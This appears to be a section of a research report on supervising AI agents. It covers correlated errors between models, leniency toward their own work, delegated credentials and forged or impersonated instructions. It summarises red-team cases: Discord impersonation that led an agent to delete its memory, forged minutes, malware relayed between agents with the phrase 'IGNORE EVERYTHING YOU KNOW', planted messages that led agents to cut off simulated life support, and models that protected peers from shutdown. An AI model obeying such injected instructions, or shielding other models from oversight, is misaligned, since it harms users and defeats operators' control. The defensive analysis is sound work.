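The table's correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of standard benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. For pairs from the same family, it was 0.53 and 0.40.

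Models also tend to make the same mistakes. This is worse for a supervisor than different mistakes, because matching answers give no sign of an error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question agreed on the wrong answer 87% of the time.

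Taking the supervisor from a different company may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models, drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families, judge the same claims, and counted how often both accepted a false one. For this comparison, they used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

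The formula shows why the benefit is small. If both agents miss 10% of faults, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping r at 0.36 but using a supervisor that misses only 5% of faults reduces them to 2.9%. An operator may therefore do better with a clearly stronger model from the same company than with a weaker one from another company, at least for honest mistakes. This may not hold for hostile text, because an attack tuned to one model may fail on another.

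Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. Better models miss fewer faults overall, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones they do miss.

The benefit of adding supervisors shrinks quickly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. By a standard formula, k votes with an average correlation of r are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. The measured average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges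 would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right in 90.9% of cases, well short of the near-certainty that nine independent judges would provide. The accuracy figures are low because Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about. The Colombian law benchmark shows a similar pattern on questions with settled answers, with a vote among 15 models scoring 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%.

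Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to calculate how often three or more will all fail together. Chen also found that all 67 models in one pool failed on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

These experiments mostly used exam-style questions, and none tested a supervisor inspecting a broken agent. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more strongly when one model judges another's output than when both judge the same fixed claims. Two sister agents running on one model probably have a higher r than two different models from one family, though separate histories and instructions would lower it.

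A simple test can expose some of the errors that models share, even when the operator doesn't know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater, and asked about each separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this test alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. An operator could similarly give a supervisor the same logs in two separate sessions, asking in one whether a repair worked and in the other whether it failed. The test can't catch a supervisor that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

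### Leniency towards familiar work

Models also tend to favour answers like their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

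Models overrate their own answers partly because of shared blind spots, since a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as right. Any further favouritism is hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, so researchers need an independent standard of quality. The bias also varies between models. In *UDA* (2025), some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

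*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for agents that repair one another. Ten models rated actions such as code changes, both in a fresh conversation and in the conversation where the model had just taken the action or appeared to have taken it.

Models were more lenient about what they had just done, especially when it was wrong. In a fresh conversation, they rated a working code change above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when a model rated its own change in the next turn, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. In one test, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Letting models reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

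However, telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The leniency came mainly from the action being in the model's own conversation. This is fairly good for sister agents, because a supervisor running in its own session doesn't have the other agent's work in its conversation as its own, even if both use the same model. A repairer that judges its own repair in the same session is in a much worse position. Starting a new session for that judgement is easy and should remove most of this bias, although the model's built-in blind spots remain.

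### Two sister agents compare notes

*Agents of Chaos* includes two cases in which Doug and Mira, which run on the same model, assessed the same threat. In case 15, a researcher posing as their owner, Andy, emailed both agents to warn that an impostor had stolen Andy's credentials and controlled his email and Discord accounts. The researcher asked the agents to stop obeying the "fake Andy".

Both agents correctly refused and identified the email as a manipulation attempt. But they confirmed their conclusion by asking Andy on Discord, the same account that was stolen, according to the email. Andy replied, "I am still me, your creator", and both treated that as proof. A thief in control of the account could have sent the same reply. The agents then reassured each other, and one called it "good redundancy" that the other had caught the attempt too.

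Shapira and colleagues describe this as an echo chamber. If the theft had been real, both agents would have relied on the same account and would probably have been fooled. Their correlation in the formula was therefore close to 1 for that fault, so the second agent added almost no protection. A supervisor with another way to reach the owner would have helped more than a third agent on the same Discord server.

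A sister agent did better in Case 16. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, so two agents on the same model don't always make the same mistake. After Andy reminded them to handle their email, both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's and warned that the researcher was approaching them both the same way, starting with a friendly research conversation, then asking them to list files, then asking them to move them. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying with that researcher's file requests.

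The warning was useful because Doug had seen the same approach and responded differently. But when Shapira and colleagues checked Mira's memory files, they found no lasting record of the new policy. Once the conversation dropped out of its context, Mira might well have complied again. Anyone reading the channel would have concluded that the agents had fixed the problem. A supervisor that opened the memory files could have seen that the policy was missing and asked Mira to write it down.

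### When a correct verdict does not hold

A supervisor can have enough information, reach the right conclusion and still give in. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes a case from when Anthropic lent its shop to the newspaper. The first version of Claudius had no manager, and journalists persuaded it to drop all its prices to zero, which left it more than $1,000 in the red. A second version, with a newer model and Seymour Cash as CEO, rejected price cuts for a while.

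Then a reporter, Katherine Long, produced forged company papers, including notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's authority to approve decisions. Claudius alerted Cash to what it described as an apparent fraud. Cash told it to ask one of four named people to confirm the notes, to expose them as fabricated if nobody did, and to accept no orders based on them in the meantime. After more discussion with Claudius, Cash accepted the supposed board decision, and everything was free again.

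Both agents had recognised the forged order, and Cash had chosen a sensible way to check it, so recognising forgeries is a separate problem from the one here. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have unravelled because its context window, the text a model can take in at once, had filled up, so that earlier goals and rules stopped guiding it. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than its public versions. If a full context window also explains Cash's behaviour, "unwilling" is misleading, and a supervisor would do better to make each decision in a short, fresh session than at the end of a long argument.

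The approvals in Anthropic's own shop suggest that training agents to be helpful is another cause. Anthropic suspects that this training led to many of the agents' problems because it made them approach business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A supervisor with the same training is likely to have the same weakness. Cash could state a strict pricing policy and still grant eight or nine requests out of ten, because each one came from a colleague pleading for a customer.

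The unwillingness may also be more direct. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, found that leading models sometimes acted to protect another model from being shut down without being asked to. The finding does not establish how often a supervisor would do this in ordinary use, and it is weak evidence of anything like loyalty between models.

An operator can limit the damage without identifying the cause. If Cash's rule against margins below 50% had been an external authorization check, the shop's software would have rejected any price that broke it, however persuasive the customer or the forged minutes. The inventory system already recorded what each item had cost, so the margin would have been simple to calculate. Cash could still have judged requests that no rule covered, and a human would have decided on any exception to the price limit.

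## Credentials handed from one agent to another

An external authorization check, such as a minimum price in the shop's software, uses the credential sent with a request to establish who is making it and what that party may do. A supervisor therefore needs a credential before it can act on another agent, and the kind it receives largely determines how much damage it can do if someone hijacks it.

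### Passwords, bearer tokens and bound tokens

The simplest method is to copy a secret. The operator pastes agent B's password or API key (a fixed string that a service accepts in place of a login) into the supervisor's configuration, and both agents use it from then on. The service can't tell the agents apart, and the operator can't cut off the supervisor without replacing B's key. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. A supervisor reads those same files when it repairs another agent.

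A token is a limited credential that a server usually issues for a particular purpose. It can carry an expiry time and a scope, which is the set of actions and resources it permits. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, without further proof, so someone who copies one from a log has the same access as the rightful holder until the token expires.

A bound token works for only one holder. It contains the fingerprint of a cryptographic key, and the holder has to sign each request with the matching private key. A thief who copies the token but not the private key can't use it. The issuer can also limit a bound token to one task and a few minutes.

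Copying a secret also makes it harder to establish which agent did what. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes impersonation, where a service can't tell A from B, from delegation, where A keeps its own identity and is known to be acting for B. Using a copied key is always impersonation. If supervisor A sends a damaging email with B's key, the records will name B as the sender.

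### The confused deputy

A supervisor that holds another agent's keys can misuse them even if nobody steals them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write anywhere in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

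A confused deputy is a component that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not indicate which one it was using.

Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, where a single object both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file instead of its name, so a user with no right to the billing file could not supply one for it.

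A supervisor can make the same mistake as the compiler. Suppose it can write to agent B's configuration file, which B can't change, and B asks it to save a diagnostic report to that file. If the supervisor complies, it overwrites the configuration with text that B chose. Similarly, because the supervisor has access to B's keys, someone with no access to B's mailbox might get B's recent emails by asking the supervisor for them "for debugging".

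Hardy's solution helps with the first case, because B would have to supply its own permission to write to the file. It is less reliable when a language model chooses which authority to use. A programmer can write the compiler to always use the user's capability for debugging output, but a model chooses again each time, and injected text can make it choose the more powerful credential. The supervisor is safer if it holds none of B's keys while it reads messages and logs, and receives a credential only when a task needs one.

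### Ten minutes to restart agent B

Suppose an owner is installing an update and wants to give the supervisor a permission that lasts ten minutes and covers only restarting agent B. A small fixed program on B's machine, the control service, performs the restart as a single operation. Only a helper agent can reach that machine over the network, so the owner also lets the supervisor pass the job to the helper.

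1. At 14:00 the owner logs in to an authorization server, which issues tokens, and requests one for the supervisor.
2. At 14:03 B stops responding. The supervisor exchanges its token for a narrower one made out to the helper.
3. The helper sends the new token to the control service and signs the request with its private key.
4. The control service checks the issuer's signature, the permitted action, the expiry time and the helper's signature, then restarts B.

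| | Owner's login | Supervisor's token | Helper's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Holder | Owner | Supervisor | Helper, with the supervisor listed as the previous holder |
| Permits | Everything on both agents | Restarting B | Restarting B once |
| Expires | When the owner logs out | 14:10 | 14:05 |
| Bound to | Owner's device | Supervisor's key | Helper's key |

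Attenuation means passing on a credential with a narrower scope than one's own, never a wider one. If Sₙ is the set of actions that the token at hop n permits, and tₙ is its expiry time, the rule is:

Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ Sₙ and tₙ₊₁ ≤ tₙ

The owner passes the supervisor almost none of its own rights over B. The supervisor cannot read B's files, change its settings or stop it without restarting it. The helper can restart B only once, and its credential expires five minutes before the supervisor's.

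A thief with the owner's password could do anything the owner can, including locking the owner out. If the supervisor's token were a bearer token, a thief who had it could restart B repeatedly until 14:10. That could keep B from finishing any work, but it wouldn't let the thief read any messages. But the token is bound, so a copy from a log would be useless without the supervisor's private key.

An attacker who hijacks the supervisor can make it sign requests without stealing anything, so binding offers no protection. Attenuation still limits the attacker to restarting B, and only for ten minutes.

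### OAuth Token Exchange, SPIFFE and macaroons

Three existing technologies provide most of what the example needs. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one application limited access to another without sharing a password. Its Token Exchange extension covers the handover at 14:03. The supervisor presents a token showing whom it is acting for, requests access to a specific service with a specific scope, and receives a new token. The new token can name the helper as the current actor and the supervisor as an earlier one. An optional field in the original token can state who may take over as actor.

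Token Exchange lets a supervisor pass on a token with fewer permissions than its own, but leaves the authorization server to enforce that limit. Jones and colleagues also require services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so the record of who passed the token along is useful for an investigation but not for access control. Cancelling the supervisor's token doesn't automatically cancel the helper's, so an operator revoking access during an incident may have to cancel both. If the server doesn't check who is requesting an exchange, a thief can trade one stolen token for others.

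*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, as a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to workloads, or running programs. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks what a program is before giving it an identity and automatically replaces the underlying keys. The supervisor can then prove which program it is without a stored password. However, a SPIFFE identity doesn't grant any permissions, and a hijacked supervisor keeps the same identity because it is still the same program.

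Macaroons are tokens that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. Each added restriction, or caveat, changes the token's signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)
sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Here K is the issuer's secret key, id identifies the token, and cᵢ is the i-th caveat, such as "expires at 14:05". HMAC combines a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The holder passes on the caveats and only the latest signature. The recipient can add a caveat with one calculation, but removing one would require the previous signature, which the recipient doesn't have. A service that knows K can recompute the whole chain and check every caveat.

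A macaroon would let the supervisor make a narrower version of its own token for the helper even if the authorization server were down. The supervisor would still hold the wider version, and a macaroon is a bearer token unless one of its caveats ties it to a particular holder.

### The tests in *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examine whether such tools can contain an agent whose model is entirely under an attacker's control. They consider four threats:

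1. Confused deputy. Injected text steers an agent into misusing authority that it legitimately holds.
2. Token theft. An attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
3. Privilege escalation. Injected text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
4. Compromised sub-agent. An attacker controls a sub-agent that has more authority than its task requires.

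From these they derive eight requirements, and judge how far each of nine standards can meet them. Their ratings for the three technologies above are:

| Requirement | Token Exchange | SPIFFE | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace all authority to a human grant | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Only narrow the scope at each hop | Partly | No | Yes |
| Bind credentials to one program | No | Yes | Partly |
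| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rotate keys automatically | No | Yes | No |
| Revoke authority promptly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident record | Partly | No | No |
| Decide on access outside the model | No | No | Yes |

These ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications. None of the nine standards fully covers revocation or record-keeping. Dantuluri and Sundi consider the last requirement, an external authorization check, the most important because a hijacked model that controls access can grant it.

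They first built a basic agent system in which every agent shared one broad bearer token and the model decided what to allow. All four attacks succeeded, as expected in a system with no defences. They then assessed four widely used products. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, and the unauthorised calls went through. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization specification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

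By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements. None is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks. MCP did somewhat better because it supports short-lived tokens and restricts each token to a particular server, but it has no way to narrow authority from one agent to the next. The paper inconsistently lists key rotation and revocation as partially supported by MCP in one table and out of scope in another.

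Real installations may not even meet the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools without authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested in the survey had at least one authentication flaw.

To show that the standards can work together, the researchers wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a short-lived token, limited to the sub-task and bound to the receiving agent. It also checks and logs every tool call. The broker blocked all four attacks and 11 more aimed at its design, such as removing a caveat or using a token derived from a revoked one. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, although random forgeries should fail against any sound signature scheme. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to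 a call to a language model.

The main test measured how many actions a compromised sub-agent could take in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A sub-agent with a shared bearer token could take all 8,100 in every scenario, while one using the broker could take only the actions its task required, an average of 1.5.

The size of that gap means little, because Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of both the environment and the tasks. They acknowledge this and stress the more general result that, with the broker, a compromised agent's reach depends on its task and doesn't grow with the environment. That result follows from the design, and the test mainly confirms that the code implements the design correctly.

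The researchers haven't tested the broker with a live model or built it into any of the frameworks. It also treats each action as an abstract pair of a tool and a resource. A real broker would have to work out what a shell command does, which is also a problem for the Agent Capability Registry. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, LLM Shield, and they haven't released the broker's code. The argument for checking access outside the model doesn't depend on their figures, but those figures can't show how well a commercial or home-made version would perform.

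### Misuse within the permitted scope

A narrow token doesn't stop an agent from doing something harmful that the token allows. Dantuluri and Sundi define a confused deputy as having the authority it misuses, so their broker can block the attack only when the harmful action falls outside the task. If an attacker plants a false log entry and the supervisor restarts B halfway through a bank transfer, every check in the example will pass.

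Operators can reduce this risk with more precise permissions. The control service could refuse to restart B unless its own health check of B had also failed, and a token for issuing refunds could name one customer and a maximum amount. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that allows this kind of detail. But someone has to know the details in advance, as with fixed status codes.

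Asking the owner to approve each action leaves the judgement to a person, provided the system can distinguish a genuine approval from a forged one. NIST warns that frequent requests lead people to click "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login prompts until they accept one.

NIST also warns that an agent with tightly limited access may look for forgotten credentials or exploit vulnerabilities to get more. Giving the supervisor a ten-minute token therefore achieves little if the supervisor can read a file containing the owner's main key. OpenClaw's default settings allow it to read such files on a personal machine, so an operator would have to move such keys out of its reach before relying on narrow tokens.

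### Binding between agents on one machine

In one of Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, the broker accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could also present the victim's identity. The researchers had assumed that identities were reliable, so they report this as a limit of the design, not a flaw. This limit matters for agents that maintain each other because a repairer may have access to the other agent's identity.

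If two agents run under the same operating-system account, each can usually read the other's files, including any private key stored there. A hijacked supervisor could then copy B's key and use B's bound tokens. Separate accounts help, as does hardware that signs requests without revealing the key, but neither helps much if the supervisor can rewrite B's instructions and have B make the request itself. Binding tokens to a key therefore protects better against an outside thief than against a supervisor with broad access.

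Agents may also share an identity by design. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them. Their requests all appear to come from the parent, so the services they contact can't apply different limits to each sub-agent. Rampalli proposed recording each handover separately. Another participant asked how agents could share a credential if using it required proof of a private key. This requirement, called key binding, would prevent sharing only if each sub-agent had its own key and couldn't use its parent's.

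### A repairer that rotates keys

Rotating a key means creating a replacement, installing it and cancelling the old one. An agent may need this when its key has expired or leaked. But a repairer that can create a key with the agent's permissions can also keep a copy, so the right to rotate an agent's keys effectively includes all of that agent's access. Attenuation can limit how long the repairer has that right, but the repairer still needs at least as much authority as the key it replaces.

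One solution is to let the repairer request a rotation without handling the new key. A fixed program creates the key and delivers it directly to B, much as OpenClaw's "doctor" command restores a configuration that the repairer can't edit. SPIRE does something similar with the identities it issues. This is harder with outside services that issue keys only to a logged-in administrator, because the fixed program then needs the administrator's login. The repairer must also have no access to B's key storage, or it can read the new key after delivery.

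Security engineers try to give each component only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply this to an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A model-driven repairer fits that description. An operator can give it narrow rights for common repairs and require a new grant for anything else, but unusual repairs will then have to wait for someone to approve them.

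### Standards for agent identity and authorization

As of late 2026, no finished standard covers the whole chain from owner to supervisor to helper. The IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is doing much of the detailed work. Its WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is developing ways for programs to prove their identity to each other. In July, the group was still revising its core documents and hoped to finish several before its November meeting.

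In September, the IETF's WIMSE group adopted the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors come from companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and the identity company Okta. The draft explains how to apply existing protocols, mainly WIMSE and OAuth, to agents and proposes no new ones. At a June meeting of the group, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said that it read like a "shopping list of standards" and did not make clear how WIMSE and OAuth would work together on authorization.

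Delegation through several agents is less settled. In June the IETF's OAuth group counted seven overlapping drafts and discussed whether it was too early to combine them. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that Token Exchange has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors over several exchanges. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, adds that existing mechanisms assume few handovers within one trust domain (systems under the same administration). Both are individual proposals, not IETF standards. Delegation between sister agents is easier because they share an operator and rarely need a long chain.

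The IETF is also considering a new working group on how agents communicate. At a July session, participants voted 154 to 51 to create the group but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38, according to the news site Forkast.

The OpenID Foundation maintains identity standards built on OAuth. In March, the threat-modelling subgroup of its community group on identity for AI submitted *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), which answered a call for advice on agent security. The foundation's AuthZEN specification gives software a standard way to check with an external service whether an action is allowed. An operator could use it to connect an agent's tools to an authorization check outside the model.

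NIST launched its own programme in February. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research into agent identity, and the guidelines it produces will be voluntary. A related project on identity and authorization began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, offered a summary of those comments but still listed the draft project description as future work. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the page uses for AI.)

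The project aims to produce a guide with worked examples built from commercial products. It will start with businesses, which have more control over their agents and systems, and may cover individuals' agents later. For now, someone who runs two agents at home has to assemble these protections from general-purpose tools.

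## Telling a genuine instruction or approval from a forged one

A narrow credential limits the damage an agent can do, but the agent still has to decide which requests to act on. Suppose agent B tells its supervisor that the operator has approved deleting last month's backups, and asks the supervisor to delete them. The supervisor has three separate questions to answer:

1. Who sent the message? A valid signature shows that it came from B.
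2. Was the sender entitled to ask? The operator lets B request its own restart, but not deletions.
3. Is the action permitted? The operator has a rule that nobody may delete a backup less than 90 days old.

B did send the message, but it had no right to ask for the deletion, which would break the rule. The signature shows only that B said the operator had approved, a claim B may have made up or copied from a hostile email.

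Whether someone is entitled to give orders is also a separate question from whether the action is permitted. The operator is entitled to give orders, but the rule would still forbid the deletion even if the operator had asked for it in person. The supervisor is allowed to restart B, but not on a stranger's word.

### Real senders without authority

Agents often obey people who are who they claim to be but have no authority to give the order. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured this with BackDrop, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a payment password to one the user has picked. Michael, one of the user's contacts, has emailed a different password because the user's choice is too short.

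With messages like Michael's present, 16 models failed an average of 42.2% of the tasks they had completed without them. This figure counts every extra failure, whether or not the agent obeyed the contact. The strongest group of models failed 55%, so greater ability did not bring better judgement about who may change an order. *Under the Influence* (2026) similarly reports that agents' skill at a task did not reliably predict their resistance to a malicious adviser's bad advice about it.

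In the scheduling experiments from *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents dropped earlier commitments because of unverified cancellation claims, some even after noting that the claim was unverified. The paper argues that better models alone probably won't fix this, because the right answer depends on local arrangements. For example, a course instructor's agent may be allowed to announce a new deadline while the other agents on the course are not. A message's wording doesn't reveal such an arrangement, so the operator has to specify it.

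### A copied display name

It can be hard to establish who sent a message. In the eighth case of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher repeatedly asked the agent Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious and said that they should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Changing a display name doesn't change the account's permanent user ID. Ash noticed that the ID didn't match Chris's and refused.

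The researcher then kept the false name and opened a new private channel. Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions in that channel, and it accepted the researcher as Chris based on the name and tone. It complied with a request to shut down and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and persona. It also let the researcher rename it and reassign administrative access. In a later test, a researcher used the same impersonation to make Ash email a false emergency warning to all its contacts.

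Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the instructions that the agent loads in every session. Ash could then have checked the ID in the new channel, but this would work only on Discord, because each service identifies accounts differently. It would also leave the comparison to the model. An operator could instead have the gateway check the sender's ID against a list of trusted IDs before the message reaches the model, and keep that list where neither the agent nor its repairer can edit it.

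A user ID identifies an account, not the person using it, so this check would not detect a stolen account. Doug and Mira had the same problem when they messaged Andy's Discord account to confirm that nobody had stolen it.

Names are also an unreliable way to tell which agent sent a message. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that some systems identify an agent by a name field that the agent fills in itself. Unless a signature ties the content to its source, a compromised agent can pass off its own message as a trusted agent's analysis.

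*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied how such labels affect an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among sub-agents. Each orchestrator had four sub-agents, one with a risky goal, and saw labels with details such as each sub-agent's model family. When the researchers swapped the family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response nearly three times as often. In one trial, an orchestrator let a sub-agent falsely labelled as belonging to the orchestrator's model family run a "cache cleaner" that deleted every cache directory. In the paper's paired examples, however, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

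Even when another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. The researchers list only 760 of their 27,826 runs under that failure, so it was uncommon overall. Of the three defences they tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. For operators of sister agents, the risk is that a message labelled as coming from the same model family may receive unearned trust.

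### Obedience to peer agents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested whether models that refuse a hostile instruction from outside will accept it from another agent. They gave 18 models, all available by July 2025, a command to decode and run malware. The command arrived in a user's message, in hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, or in a request from another agent that had read such a document.

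The researchers wrote six versions of the attack and ran each up to three times. They called a model vulnerable if the malware ran even once, which makes the headline figures high. Counting each combination of model and attack version separately gives a fuller picture:

| Source of the command | Vulnerable models | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
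| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

On average, a request from another agent worked only slightly better than one from a user, but the difference was much larger for the more resistant models. Claude Opus 4 ran the malware in response to two of the six versions of the request when they came from a user, one when they came from a document, and five when they came through another agent. Llama 4 refused all six from users and documents but ran the malware for four from another agent.

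The experiment doesn't prove that models trust other agents simply because they are agents, since the comparison changed more than the sender. The attacks on users' agents and documents wrapped the command in phrases such as "IGNORE EVERYTHING YOU KNOW", while the second agent received the bare command. A model that relies on manipulative wording to recognise an attack therefore had less evidence of one. The second agent's instructions also encouraged it to comply by stating that other agents would invoke it to complete operations.

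It does show a realistic danger in maintenance. A supervisor that reads a log containing a malicious command may pass on only the command, without the odd phrasing that would have made the next agent suspicious.

Giving models narrow tools sometimes helped block the attack. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool meant only for ping, a program that tests network connections. Users and documents could still get the models to add the malware command after the network address, but when the request came from another agent, all three models extracted the address and ignored the rest. The attack through another agent worked on all three when the tool was the Linux file-search program "find", which, despite its name, can also run other commands.

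### The same message under different labels

The closest test on newer models varied the message's status but not its text. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat, with instructions to keep four crew members alive. From the seventh four-hour shift on, the data the agents had to read included a planted message with an argument that the duty did not apply, for instance because the habitat was only a rehearsal.

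In some runs, the agent's instructions described the channel carrying this message as its own commission, to be treated as its assignment. In others, they described the channel as communication from peers. Grok 4.7 shut off life support in all six runs with the first description and in none of the six with the second. With only six runs, seeing no shutdowns under the second description is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%.

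The peer label was weaker protection for an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which shut off life support in 10 of 20 runs with that label and in all 16 with the trusted label. With the trusted label, GPT-6 shut off life support in one of 33 runs, compared with 16 of 17 for GPT-5.6, but Habdank did not test GPT-6 with the peer label. Claude Sonnet 5 never shut off life support in 13 runs. Habdank had refined the messages against earlier models, mainly Grok, so new messages written for GPT-6 or Sonnet 5 might cause more shutdowns.

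Lupinacci's second agent expected to carry out other agents' requests, while in Habdank's test only the trusted label presented the messages as the agent's assignment. Together, the results suggest that whether an agent obeys a message depends more on how much authority its instructions give the channel than on whether the sender is an agent. An operator who writes "follow the supervisor's instructions" in B's AGENTS.md also gives that authority to anyone who takes over the supervisor.

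Other cues have a similar effect. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where You Inject Matters* that a GPT-5.4 agent followed a planted instruction 2.6 times as often in a documentation file as in a code or data file. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), lower-status agents complied more often with unsafe requests from higher-status agents, and a supervisor has higher status by design.

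Newer models' better results are still weak grounds for letting a model decide which instructions to follow. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) gave models a record calling for data to be kept and a planted instruction to delete it. The models deleted the data in only 132 of 7,500 trials, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of its 500. But about 120 of the deletions came from one model, GPT-4.1-mini, which obeyed the planted instruction every time with some prompts and never with others.

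The low total may also overstate the models' judgement, because a model that refuses both genuine and forged instructions isn't telling them apart. In the same test format, some models almost never carried out a deletion the user had explicitly authorised until the researchers added a message from the user at the end.

### A compromised reviewer

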